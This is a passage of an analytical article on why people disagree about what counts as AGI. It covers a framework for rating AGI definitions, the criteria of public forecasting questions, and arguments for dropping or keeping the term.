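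A disagreement is about facts if some observation would settle it. Evaluators could give Astra the tasks designed by Hendrycks and colleagues and replace the "unknown" in that row with a number. They could also run Astra on the freelance projects. These gaps exist only because nobody has published the results.

Other disagreements would remain however many tests were run. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because learning to predict text gave models abilities that nobody had directly trained. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better from much less text. Both men know how much text a language model reads in training, but they disagree about whether needing that much disqualifies it as AGI.

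People similarly disagree about which of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores measures the system that the definition refers to, though nobody questions either score.

Sometimes people have to decide what a word means before they can look for evidence. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Astra helped with the theorem on gaps between prime numbers, but whether that contradicts Goertzel depends on what he would accept as creative.

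Huxiu instead takes the disagreement as evidence that Astra isn't AGI, arguing that the dispute would have disappeared if AI had really crossed the threshold. This would be reasonable if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but people who mean different things by AGI can disagree indefinitely, however capable the system is. For example, someone who thinks AGI must be conscious won't be persuaded by a robot's ability to make coffee.

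### Which definitions can settle a dispute

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares the definitions themselves and not the systems. The paper's framework, DAF-AGI, has five criteria for whether a definition could settle a public dispute:

- *Clear test*: competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- *Breadth*: the definition fixes a wide range of abilities in advance, or requires success at unfamiliar tasks.
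- *Autonomy*: it specifies whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- *Comparison*: it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- *Stability*: nobody can change the rule after seeing the results, and old results remain interpretable after a revision.

Aguilera Briones rates one example of each kind of definition as high, partial or low on each criterion:

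| Kind of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
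| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition gets the top rating on every criterion, and the one that makes it easiest to announce AGI does worst. To show why, Aguilera Briones examines the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. "Many tasks" lets the speaker pick the tasks, which makes the standard less demanding than "well-educated adult" suggests. Someone who beats a decathlete in four events hasn't shown that they are the better decathlete. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the first kind of definition. It failed under the last three, and under the economic definition it couldn't be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

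DAF-AGI also includes questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise it. DAF-AGI doesn't rate the answers, because a company with a financial interest can still write a good definition. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why the answers matter. The two companies could renegotiate who judged a claim of AGI, and what depended on it, because both had signed the contract. A government that copies a company's definition into its own rules has no such power to renegotiate. Aguilera Briones argues that such a government should at least be able to check and contest the definition, which costs far less than building its own AI.

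Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned all the ratings, and acknowledges that independent evaluators might reach different results. One rating also looks too generous after Astra's result. Chollet's definition is rated "high" for having a clear test because it comes with a benchmark, but the foundation behind the benchmark doesn't regard Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The foundation is probably right, but that means the benchmark isn't a clear test of AGI, since a system can score almost perfectly without settling the question.

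### What a forecast needs

Aguilera Briones notes that the best definition depends on its purpose. A safety rule should take effect early, even if that causes some false alarms, while a contract needs a verdict that both sides will accept. Forecasters need a question that somebody can answer on a future date, whatever happens in the meantime.

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the site's users to predict when a single system would be able to do all of the following:

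- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
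- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2026. By October it had slipped to 17 October 2027, even though AI had improved. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, counted three of the four conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game.

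That count is too generous under the exact wording. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system. A newer model could probably do all three. However, the SAT condition also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data. Data drawn from much of the internet very likely includes more than ten, and companies rarely publish what their training data contains. The limit was presumably meant to rule out memorisation, but a strict reading could disqualify even a model that proves new theorems.

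Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that it would meet the Atari condition, because *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, whereas nothing moves in ARC-AGI-3 until the player does. Someone also has to test the system on this 1980s game under the right conditions, so a forecast of October 2027 is partly a forecast of when that will happen.

Metaculus has a second question, about full AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria, requires a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to unmask the machine. The system must also answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Copies of the Metaculus page on the Longterm Wiki show an estimate of April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. Both estimates predate Astra.

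The model car requirement could determine when the question resolves. Suppose AI can do every office job by 2029, but no robot can assemble the car until 2033. The question would then resolve in 2033, and a government that had used even a correct forecast of that date to prepare for unemployment among office workers would be four years late.

It is also unclear how many forecasters read these conditions closely. If half of them predict when a system will pass the listed tests and the other half predict when AGI as they understand it will arrive, the median isn't a good forecast of either. A narrower question, such as when an agent will complete half of the Remote Labor Index, would reduce this confusion.

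### The case for dropping the word

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. When all existing AI was narrow, the term was useful for indicating a direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions but fall far short of others', so the term no longer indicates a clear direction. In her example, three people may think they are discussing the same thing when one uses "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, another to mean AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third to mean AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

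Toner's complaint about the term "AGI" is that listeners no longer roughly understand what a speaker means by it. She doesn't object to vague words in general, since people manage with words like "love" and "justice" that are vague but still roughly understood.

She suggests naming the milestone that matters and explaining why. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could talk about fully automated AI research. Someone worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI as adaptable as people, and someone worried about extinction could talk about self-sufficient AI. These milestones may arrive years apart and call for different preparations. For the more distant future, she likes vivid descriptions such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

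Toner would keep "superintelligence" for now, because it is still far enough away for the word to indicate the direction AI is heading. By her own argument, the word will also stop being useful once AI gets close enough that the differences between its definitions matter, and that may happen soon. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for over a century, and one of her readers complains that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing.

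### The case for keeping it

The best argument for keeping the word is that people can make a vague term precise wherever precision matters. "Adult" is vague too, since people mature at different ages, but laws can set one age for voting and another for buying alcohol. A contract or a law could likewise define AGI for its own purpose, without waiting for philosophers to agree. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes one way to do so, a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs a task that neither the AI nor the human it competes with has seen in advance.

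However, only the definition matters in such a document. If a contract gives one company certain rights once an AI can pass a specified test, calling that AI "AGI" only adds a risk that readers will assume the word means something else. OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reason to make the word precise, but they ended up with fixed dates and a fixed total, and their published terms don't explain why.

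The argument is stronger for promises that companies have already made. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. If everyone stops using the word, this promise will be easier to forget. To hold OpenAI to it, people have to ask what the company meant by AGI, and Brockman's description of AGI as a spiritual concept doesn't adequately answer that question.

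Public debate also needs short words. Todd would prefer more precise terms, such as the AI Futures Project's "automated coder" and "superhuman AI researcher", though he concedes that they are less catchy and that almost all internet searches are still for "AI" or "AGI". Karnofsky's "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, hasn't caught on either. But Todd reports that only about 10% of the public know what AGI stands for, so most people would lose little if experts chose a clearer term.

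The word "AGI" is probably worth keeping as a name for the subject, but it is a poor criterion for making decisions. Anyone who announces AGI, bets on it or makes a rule depend on it should also state what they expect to observe. If Huang had written that Astra learns unfamiliar games in as few moves as people do, readers could have checked the claim against the results.
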